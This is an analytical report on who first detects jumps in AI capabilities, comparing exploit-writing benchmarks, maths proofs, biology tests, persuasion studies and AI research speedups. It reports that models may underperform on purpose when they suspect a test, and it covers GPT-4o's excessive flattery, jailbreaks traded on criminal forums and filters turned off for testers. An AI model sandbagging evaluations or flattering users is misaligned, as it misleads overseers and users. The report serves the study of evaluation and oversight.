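The companies disagree in their joint statement. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The disagreement depends largely on how far ahead American companies are. If rivals are years behind, a pause has little downside and keeps a dangerous method out of circulation, but if they are only months behind, it could let another country find the next weakness first.

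### Foreign models and state hackers

Governments may have a better chance of noticing first when the developer is foreign, because intelligence agencies spy on companies abroad. American agencies do pay attention to Chinese developers, and in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' outputs) on an industrial scale. But that warning was about copying, which the agencies could have learned about from the American companies whose models were copied.

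The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people in the West when it released R1, a strong open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. On the same day its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang. The Chinese government had evidently noticed the company by then, but DeepSeek had already published R1's base model in December, and the invitation doesn't show that officials had seen R1 early or understood what it could do. American officials could download R1 when everyone else did, so any head start they had would have come from intelligence they have not made public.

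A state can also discover an ability by using it in an attack. If the Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude Code reported back to their sponsors, someone in the Chinese government may have learned before Anthropic did that Claude could be used this way. Anthropic could see what the hackers typed into Claude, but not what they told their superiors.

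## Whether early access or testing effort matters more

The state-sponsored hackers who used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations had no early access to it, and found out what it could do by using the publicly available product. Developers have every model before anyone else, so they will almost always notice a capability jump first if early access is what matters most. But if effort and ideas matter more, an outsider can be first even with a model that has been on sale for months.

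The best evidence comes from exploit writing, where several groups tested the same models in 2026 with different amounts of help. Effort greatly affected what a model achieved, but it rarely let an older model catch up with a much better one.

### How testers draw out an ability

Elicitation usually starts with the prompt. A tester can describe the task more clearly, add worked examples, ask for reasoning before the answer or tell the model not to give up. Next, the tester can give the model tools, such as a web browser, a debugger or a program that checks its work. The tester can then let the model make many attempts and keep the best one. A bigger budget buys more and longer attempts. Finally, the tester can train the model further on the task. Developers can do this with any of their models, but outsiders can do it freely only with open-weight models.

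In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare the gains from such methods by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a better prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, and reaching 60% without it would have taken five times as much training compute, the prompt has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

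Most of the methods reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a gain above 9 on many tests. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers had a gain above 26 on a maths test, but used about 200 times as much compute per answer. Further training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

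These figures suggest that an outsider with good ideas could get results that a developer without them would need a much bigger model to match. However, each gain applies only to particular tests. A calculator, for example, doesn't help a model translate French. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, had limited confidence in the individual estimates, and did not know how far the gains would add up if someone combined the methods.

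Newer experiments on a harder task are less encouraging for outsiders. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gave them the fix for each flaw. The researchers measured progress in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running an attacker's own code. Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

They then varied the help the models received. In one version, the testing program coached the model, for example by asking it to continue when it stopped early. With coaching, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier on 22 flaws, up from 13. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its attempts. With OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier on 20 flaws at about a fifth of the cost. It also completed one exploit, up from none.

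Without coaching or special tools, Mythos Preview reached the middle tier on 35 flaws and completed exploits for 18. Coaching therefore closed about 40% of GPT-5.5's gap with Mythos Preview in the middle tier, but the best help available closed only about 6% of the gap in complete exploits. More attempts helped Mythos Preview too. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of these tests, counts 21 flaws with complete exploits when coached attempts are included.

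Extra time also helps some models much more than others. *ExploitGym* (2026), a set of 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, normally allows two hours for each flaw. When the researchers allowed six, Opus 4.6 produced about 15 exploits in the first half hour and almost none after that, while Mythos Preview kept producing more well after two hours. AISI also finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets. Extra testing effort therefore helps most when the tester has the newest model, and that tester is usually the model's developer.

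Some kinds of testing also need the developer's permission. *ExploitGym* tested GPT-5.5 through a programme in which OpenAI turns off its safety filters for approved researchers. The model exploited 120 flaws this way, compared with none when it was given ordinary prompts with the usual filters on.

### Why an older model seemed to do better

One pair of results seems to favour effort strongly, because a researcher working alone apparently got more out of an older model than Anthropic got out of its successor. In January 2026 the researcher, Heelan, reported that agents running on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had written more than 40 exploits. In April Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the newer Opus 4.6 generally had a success rate near 0% at developing exploits on its own.

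Anthropic's main published evidence was the Firefox test. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two working exploits. A companion article, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), puts the number of attempts at about 350 and reports that Opus 4.5 never succeeded when Anthropic gave it the same test.

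When the two models took the same test, the newer one did better. It is unclear why Opus 4.5 did so well on one test and so badly on the other. The table compares Heelan's test with Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6. In both, the agents received the flaw and an input that triggered it, so they did not have to find a flaw themselves.

| | Heelan, Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | How much of the gap it could explain |
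|---|---|---|---|
| Target | QuickJS, about 74,000 lines of code | Firefox's JavaScript engine, at least ten times as large | Probably most |
| Flaws | One | Dozens | Much of the contrast between the headline figures |
| Attempts | Usually ten per scenario | About 350 in total | Almost none |
| Budget per attempt | Up to about $30 | About $11 on average | A little |
| Definition of success | Do something QuickJS forbids, such as open a command line | Read a secret file and copy its contents elsewhere | Very little |

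Part of the contrast comes from comparing a count with a rate. Heelan's 40 or more exploits all attacked the same flaw, and GPT-5.2 wrote some of them. Anthropic's figure is a success rate over attempts on dozens of flaws. Models exploited one flaw in each test.

The number of attempts can't explain much, because Anthropic made far more in total than Heelan did. If Anthropic spread its 350 attempts evenly over about 50 flaws, it made seven per flaw, close to Heelan's ten.

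Heelan's budget per attempt was nearly three times Anthropic's. If successes rose in proportion to spending, Opus 4.6 would have produced about five exploits with Heelan's budget instead of two. That estimate may be too high, given how quickly the model stalled in *ExploitGym*.

Different definitions of success don't explain the gap, since Heelan and Anthropic used similarly strict ones and both had a program check the result. A looser definition can raise the count. In *ExploitGym*, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 flaws when only the intended flaw counted, and 36 when any flaw in the program did. Defences don't explain the gap either, since Heelan switched on several while Anthropic had removed some of Firefox's.

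The remaining explanation is the difference between the targets. QuickJS is much simpler than a browser's engine, and *Anamnesis*, Heelan's technical write-up, describes the flaw as powerful, letting an attacker control both what to write and where. This conclusion rests on elimination, because nobody has published a test of the same model on both targets with the same budget and tools. Mythos Preview usually passed the Firefox test, though, so it wasn't impossible.

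*Anamnesis* also reports that Heelan never ran Opus 4.5 on his hardest scenario, because it had struggled with similar tasks and he wanted to concentrate his budget on GPT-5.2. A reader who sees only that Opus 4.5 left two scenarios unsolved could mistake the untested one for a failure.

### What more effort could get from Opus 4.6

A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company Hacktron showed how much more a person could get out of an older model. In *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), Hacktron's technology chief describes using Claude Opus to attack the outdated version of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. The work took a week, 2.3 billion tokens, $2,283 and about 20 hours of his time. Nearly all the money was spent on Opus 4.6, according to Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*.

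That is about 200 times what Anthropic spent on an average Firefox attempt. The model tried 27 approaches that failed. The human steering it didn't teach it how to write exploits, but he stopped hopeless sessions and eventually chose which flaws it should use. Discord also lacked one of the usual browser defences. The result is therefore compatible with a success rate near zero for Opus 4.6 working alone, but it shows that this rate was a poor guide to what a skilled person could do with the model. Ben Asher and colleagues had already described their result as a floor on the model's ability.

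Heelan's experiments gave an early warning of this kind about 11 weeks before the Mythos Preview announcement. Anyone who read them had good reason to expect exploit-writing to improve, but the experiments could not show how large the next jump would be, because measuring it required access to the new model. In *ExploitGym*, with two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran both sets of trials and gave Mythos Preview some extra instructions, so the comparison isn't perfectly even, but prompting alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

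Effort may matter more for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to selected companies. However, Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already scanned their code with several other AI tools.

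For skills that mostly involve exploiting flaws, Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. An outsider with an older model would have struggled to make up that difference through testing effort alone.

### Twenty experts and a million users

An invented example shows how access and effort combine. Suppose a developer has 20 experts, each with a 5% chance of finding a certain capability in any given week. The chance that all 20 miss it that week is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 64%. If the model has a million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance per week, the chance that at least one of them finds it in a week is almost the same, about 63%.

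But the experts get the model six weeks before users do, and by release their chance has risen to 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%. A team of outside testers with one week's access would need 120 equally good experts to do as well. In this example, early access helps only because it gives the developer time to put in more effort.

The calculation assumes that each expert's chance of success in any week is independent of the other experts and the other weeks. But colleagues share training, tools and priorities, and a method that failed last week will probably fail again this week. If none of the 20 looks in the right area, they have no chance of success, however long they search.

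Suppose there is a 30% risk that the developer overlooks the area. Its chance of finding the capability is then 45% after one week and 70% after six, and more weeks can't raise it above 70%. Adding an outside team of the same size, with its own 30% risk and only one week of access, would raise the chance that at least one team finds the capability to 83%. Once a developer has had a few weeks, bringing in people with different ideas can therefore help more than giving the same staff more time.

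Users aren't independent either, because they copy one another's prompts and ask for many of the same things. If a million users behave like 100,000 independent ones, the chance that any of them finds the capability in a week falls from 63% to about 10%, and whoever finds it must still recognise it.

The real cases fit this pattern fairly well. Anthropic regularly tested its models' ability to write exploits, so it was already checking for the relevant skill when Mythos Preview arrived. OpenAI had measured GPT-3's arithmetic but hadn't tried the kind of conversation that AI Dungeon players used, so its earlier access to the model didn't help.

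### Tests that hide a jump

A tester with early access and plenty of money can still miss a jump if the test is too easy. On a saturated test, where strong models already score about as high as possible, a much better model gets nearly the same score.

The highest achievable score on CyberGym may be well below 100%. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of its flaws are described too vaguely. Models also get credit only for triggering the intended flaw, which the instructions don't make very clear. Anthropic found that leading models can crash the program in at least 95% of tasks if any flaw counts. Mythos Preview's moderate gain on CyberGym, which Newport treated as ordinary progress, may therefore understate how much better the model was.

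Saturated tests also made GPT-5.5 look about as good as Mythos Preview. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, but others used tests on which both models were near the maximum score. *ExploitBench* later showed a wide gap. *ExploitGym* showed a smaller one, with 157 flaws for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel.

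Cheng and colleagues say no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. *ExploitBench* appeared 38 days later. An outsider who got the model on the day of the announcement and used only public tests might have missed most of the jump. AISI's own tasks are also too easy without its token limit, because the best models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task they can handle.

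Tests can also understate what a model can do if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The Information, a technology news site, reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos's outputs mentioned being tested more often than those of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such mentions are an imperfect measure, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, or mention it and try just as hard. Researchers have shown in artificial settings that models can underperform on purpose, but those results don't establish how often they do so in ordinary tests.

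If models do score lower when a task looks like a test, ordinary use becomes more informative than formal testing. A developer's staff can compare a model's test results with weeks of real work, but an outside tester with a few days and a set of artificial tasks usually can't. Users also have an advantage, since most of their requests don't look like tests.

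## How the first to notice varies by capability domain

Access and effort help someone notice a capability jump only if they can tell what the results mean. A program can confirm within seconds that an exploit works, but not that a chatbot has made its users lonelier or that a model has sped up a research team.

Who notices a capability jump first in a given domain depends mostly on how easily someone can check a result, how many people are able to judge it, and whether the effect shows in one output or only across many people. If checking is easy and one output is enough, anyone with access could be first. If few people can judge a result, the first person to see it may not be the one who recognises the jump. Detecting an effect that shows only across many people takes a large study or the records of a product that millions use.

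Heelan needed only one successful run to know that GPT-5.2 could write an exploit. By contrast, suppose a chatbot raises support for a policy from 50% to 53% among the people who talk to it. A researcher would need about 4,400 people who talked to it and another 4,400 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### Software security

Software security is the domain where outsiders can most easily notice a capability jump, because anyone with access to a model can use a program to confirm a crash or an exploit. Anthropic was the first to notice the jump in Mythos Preview mainly because hardly anyone else had the model. Skilled people still have to judge how serious a flaw is and repair it, but they do this after someone has noticed the capability.

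### Mathematics

Mathematicians can also verify results with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof once someone has written it in Lean's formal language. Experts no longer have to read such a proof to confirm that it is correct, but they still have to decide whether it is new and how important it is.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof by an AI model that this can happen. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the model was not available to the public.

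OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training a model since 28 August and had seen unprecedented results on its benchmarks by 1 September. That day, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, so they set the model to work on all the open ones, running it as groups of agents that could exchange messages and run code.

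Nearly 100 of the agents first spent about 50 hours settling a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

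OpenAI therefore had the proof eight days after it began training the model, and announced it three days later. Anthropic took 42 days to announce Mythos Preview after its staff began using it widely. OpenAI was faster partly because it had no software to repair first, and partly because the proof was easy to check. OpenAI put the cost of the search in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science. At that cost, few outsiders could have made this discovery even with access to the model.

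The rumour was wrong. It came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately. With a great deal of help from Claude and OpenAI's models, they had proved that fluids obeying the Euler equations can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on them, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. They had the Euler result on 15 August, and Lean confirmed it a week later, before OpenAI began training its new model.

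OpenAI was the first to notice what its new model could do. But it looked because it had heard a garbled version of news from two expert users, who had already recognised that AI could help settle questions of this kind.

The two sides dispute how much OpenAI owed to the pair. Buckmaster has pointed out that almost nobody else was using a smooth outside force to attack the problem, and OpenAI's proof uses one too. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it, and that the proofs differ significantly. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but it considers this unlikely. Forkast reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

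The dispute is partly about credit, but it also affects what the proof shows about the model. If the training data contained traces of the pair's approach, the proof would still be valid, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model could do alone. OpenAI's staff also gave the agents some guidance by using the company's coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and passing them on to the others. Checking the proof in Lean can't show how much either kind of help mattered.

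Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is the one mathematicians wanted. The official problem allows for an outside force, so OpenAI solved it as written. But Scientific American reported that many experts think of the problem without such a force and might regard the solution as a loophole.

Other mathematical discoveries divide in a similar way. Smithsonian Magazine mentions that an internal OpenAI model solved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, whereas Lichtman, Tao and other mathematicians recognised a useful new method in the output of a model they could use themselves. In cryptography, Anthropic's researchers could check the attack on HAWK much faster than the one on AES.

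### Biology and chemistry

Far fewer people can test a model's biological skills. Real experiments require a laboratory, and confirming that a model could help make a dangerous virus would mean trying to make one. Testers therefore ask the model questions or run computer simulations, which leave some doubt about what would happen in practice. Safety filters also block many of the relevant requests, so the developer's permission matters a great deal. OpenAI says it has given outside biology testers versions of its models both with and without these safeguards.

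The best-known outside test is the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), which SecureBio developed with several partners. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with images. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for picking out every true one. Thirty-six expert virologists, who answered questions from their own specialities and could use the internet, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

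Many outsiders were surprised when a model beat specialists at these problems, because people normally learn to solve them through experience. But a high score doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through real laboratory work, where much depends on manual skill.

SecureBio and its partners published the results in April 2025, less than a week after o3's release. OpenAI had given the first general warning in February, when it wrote in the system card for a research tool called deep research that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The outside testers added a comparison with human experts that anybody could understand.

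Developers need outsiders to help compare a model with human specialists on biology tasks, and a programmer at home could not arrange such a test. For one test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an unpublished sequence-design task that specialists in machine learning and biology had taken since 2018, and sent the model's answers to the company Dyno for grading. On average, the model beat three-quarters of the people, though not the best of them.

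A model's developers sometimes overlook a dangerous use until someone asks about it. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues describe such a case in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose AI model proposed new molecules for medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to a conference to speak about how others could misuse such technology. The company's researchers had never seriously considered the question.

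To prepare, the company had its model look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The company made none of them, so nobody knows how many predictions were right. The developer discovered this use of its model, but only after a government laboratory had asked the question. The case suggests governments can help people notice a capability without access to the model.

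Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for the genes of dangerous proteins. In October 2023, Microsoft researchers including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz discovered that freely available AI tools could redesign such proteins so that the software often missed them. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. Although Microsoft develops AI, the researchers were acting as outside testers because other people had made most of the tools and safeguards they tested.

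They alerted the makers of the screening software privately and spent about ten months helping to repair it. The updated software caught, on average, 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. A preprint described the effort in December 2024, and the journal *Science* published the full study in October 2025, two years after the discovery. The researchers still restricted access to the most sensitive details. A long lag can mean that people acted responsibly, since announcing the gap early would have alerted attackers before anyone had closed it.

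### Persuasion and emotional influence

People can't tell from reading an argument how many minds it will change, even if they wrote it. Researchers therefore measure a model's persuasiveness by randomly assigning people to talk to the model, a person or neither, and then comparing the groups.

OpenAI was worried about persuasion by 2019, when it held back GPT-2 partly because people could use the model to write misleading news. But outsiders produced some of the first measurements. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn and colleagues at Georgetown University picked the best of GPT-3's short messages about American sanctions on China and showed them to survey respondents. Opposition to sanctions was twice as high among people who had read messages against sanctions as among people who had read none. The study appeared about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

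Later studies tested conversations. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without the facts, it did about as well as a person. The group released its first results in March 2024, a few weeks before Anthropic published its own study of how persuasive Claude's written arguments were.

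*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 models. Further training for persuasion increased a model's persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and better prompts increased it by as much as 27%. The most persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. Someone who tested only the standard version of a model would have underestimated how persuasive it could become, just as testers have underestimated older models' skill at writing exploits.

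Users were the first to report the problem in the best-known case of emotional influence. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas and endorsing users' doubts and anger. By 27 April Sam Altman had publicly agreed that the model flattered people too much, and the next day OpenAI began withdrawing the update.

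OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a model update that flattered users too much. Before the release, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it went ahead. Nobody recognised how much the behaviour mattered until ordinary users complained.

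Excessive flattery is more a tendency than a skill, so this isn't strictly a capability jump. It was also unusually easy to notice, because a single absurd compliment could make a user suspect a problem, and users could quickly see from other people's posts that it wasn't a fluke. The persuasion studies, by contrast, needed thousands of participants because each person's change of mind was small and could have had other causes.

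Deeper effects on emotions would be much harder for users to notice. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. At that rate, an outside tester who examined a thousand users would expect to find one or two, but 700 million users would include more than a million. Only the developer has the records to count them, and even the developer can't tell from those records alone whether the chatbot caused the attachment or lonely people were more likely to use it.

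### AI research itself

The effect of AI on AI research is even harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can show how capable a model is, but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one. Measuring that speedup takes evidence from inside the companies, which their staff can easily misread.

In the first weeks after Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic, staff made several claims that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but either smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In other cases, who deserved the credit became less clear once colleagues reconstructed the full history of the project.

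In these cases, the staff thought they had noticed a jump, but closer examination didn't support it. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it checked only the positive claims. It could have missed useful contributions that nobody thought to credit to the model.

Formal tests didn't settle the matter. Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks to show when a model was not yet good enough to speed up research much. Mythos Preview beat the thresholds for top human performance on all of them, as had the models just before it, so the tasks could no longer rule out a large speedup. Anthropic's index of general ability also rose 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the run-up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the company divided the period. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the faster rise to human discoveries, but said the details were too sensitive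 to publish.

Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace its researchers rested mainly on the judgement of one official, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. The company also surveyed 18 of its staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools. METR had little confidence in such surveys. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says Anthropic's assessment of the previous model, Opus 4.6, relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

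Even people who accept the same survey figures disagree about what they mean. Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that its overall progress was still less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up researchers' work only about fivefold would be enough. If Redwood is right and the survey is accurate, Anthropic was already close to doubling its pace in April.

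Outsiders can do little more than reason from the numbers a company publishes. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He based this on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which outsiders can't check.

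In September Anthropic published a more systematic estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised, and it did none of the work fully autonomously.

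To get these figures, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. The result could be too high if Claude overrates its own work. The figures also measure tasks rather than progress, and one human idea may matter more than a hundred routine experiments. Still, modest rating errors would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. Staff got Mythos Preview only in the last days of February, so the low starting figure mostly describes work with older models.

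METR examined the question from inside Anthropic between August and October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by assisting researchers, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's August risk report, which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), said AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

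Other people can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. It also reports that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of what they had seen, which suggests that access alone doesn't make this kind of jump easy to recognise.

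### The domains compared

The table covers cases where the order of discovery is reasonably clear. It leaves out cryptography, and its counts are too small to treat as rates.

| Domain | Cases | First to notice | Lag | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | 5 | Developers in two (Mythos Preview, Big Sleep), outside testers in two (Fang and colleagues, Heelan), attackers using a public product in one | Days from wide internal use to recognition for Mythos Preview; five weeks to five months from release to publication for the outside testers | A program can confirm a crash or an exploit |
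| Mathematics | 4 | OpenAI in two (Navier–Stokes, the 1946 Erdős problem), expert users in two (Euler with an outside force, the 1966 conjectures) | Eight days from the start of training to the Navier–Stokes proof | Software can check a proof, but experts must judge its novelty and importance |
| Biology and chemistry | 3 | Outside testers in two (virology questions, DNA screening), a developer in one after a government laboratory's invitation | Less than a week from o3's release to the virology results; two years from discovery to journal publication for DNA screening | Few people can test safely, and publication may have to wait for repairs |
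| Persuasion and emotional influence | 2 | Outside testers for persuasion, users for GPT-4o's flattery | About a year from GPT-3's announcement to the Georgetown study; three days for GPT-4o | Persuasion shows only across many people, but blatant flattery shows in one reply |
| AI research | 1, plus the early false claims about Mythos Preview | Developer | Unknown; the change came between February and August 2026, and Anthropic published it in September | The evidence is inside the company and hard to interpret |

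## How the first to notice varies with access to the model

Outsiders know little about how much AI speeds up AI research because the evidence stays inside the companies. The same is true of any ability in a model that only its developer can use. As the developer widens access, more people can look for new abilities, and what they can do to the model also changes.

| Access | Who can look | What they can do to the model |
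|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer's staff and their guests | Staff can retrain it, switch off its safeguards and run it at any scale |
| Selected partners | Approved companies, testers and agencies | Give it tasks, sometimes with the safeguards off |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | Give it tasks that the filters and usage rules allow |
| Open weights | Anyone with powerful enough computers | Retrain it, remove its refusals and keep a copy for good |

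### Internal models

While a model is internal, nobody outside the company can be first to notice a jump unless someone tells them or leaks it. Unreleased models produced both the Navier–Stokes proof and the cryptography findings of 2026, and in each case outsiders could not know until someone at the company spoke.

Public comparisons of models usually leave this period out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates each closed model from the day the public could use it, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Dating Mythos Preview from its announcement instead of from wide internal use would leave out 42 days.

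### Selected partners

Partners can sometimes see abilities that the public can't. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, ran closed American models with safeguards off. The public versions have safeguards on, so an ordinary customer who gave them the same tasks might have got only refusals.

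A developer doesn't always know who has access to its model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg based this on documents and one unnamed person. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and that Anthropic was investigating.

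Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) compares the group with CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, which still had no access when Bloomberg's story appeared two weeks later. If the group did avoid cybersecurity, it probably learned little about the skill that had alarmed Anthropic. A hostile group might have tried that skill first, and would have had good reason to keep the results secret.

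### Public services

Once a model is available as a public service, millions of people can try it, but filters may hide the abilities that matter most. The security company Forescout asked eight models from 2026 to find flaws in two short programs and write exploits for two others. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity, found both flaws but refused to write either exploit, so the test could not measure its skill at writing them. *ExploitGym* had the same problem with GPT-5.5.

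Filters and rules may discourage honest testers more than criminals. Forescout's researchers found people on criminal forums advertising stolen subscriptions and sharing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. A researcher who tries a jailbreak under her own name could lose her account or face a legal threat, because companies' usage rules often forbid attempts to get round safeguards.

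Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that developers should give good-faith testers a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Many software companies already promise this to people who report security flaws. The paper also calls for standard reports and a shared system for distributing them, since a flaw in one company's model may affect other companies too.

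An attacker could pose as a researcher to get this protection. A developer could guard against that by protecting only people who report their findings promptly and harm nobody. It could also approve researchers in advance, as OpenAI does for some cybersecurity work, but then the company decides who can test the model. The proposal is mainly about flaws in AI systems, but it would also help with capability jumps, because someone who had to break a usage rule to discover an ability has a good reason not to publish it.

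### Open weights

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people can permanently remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. Others can also train the model further after its release, which can give it abilities the developer never measured.

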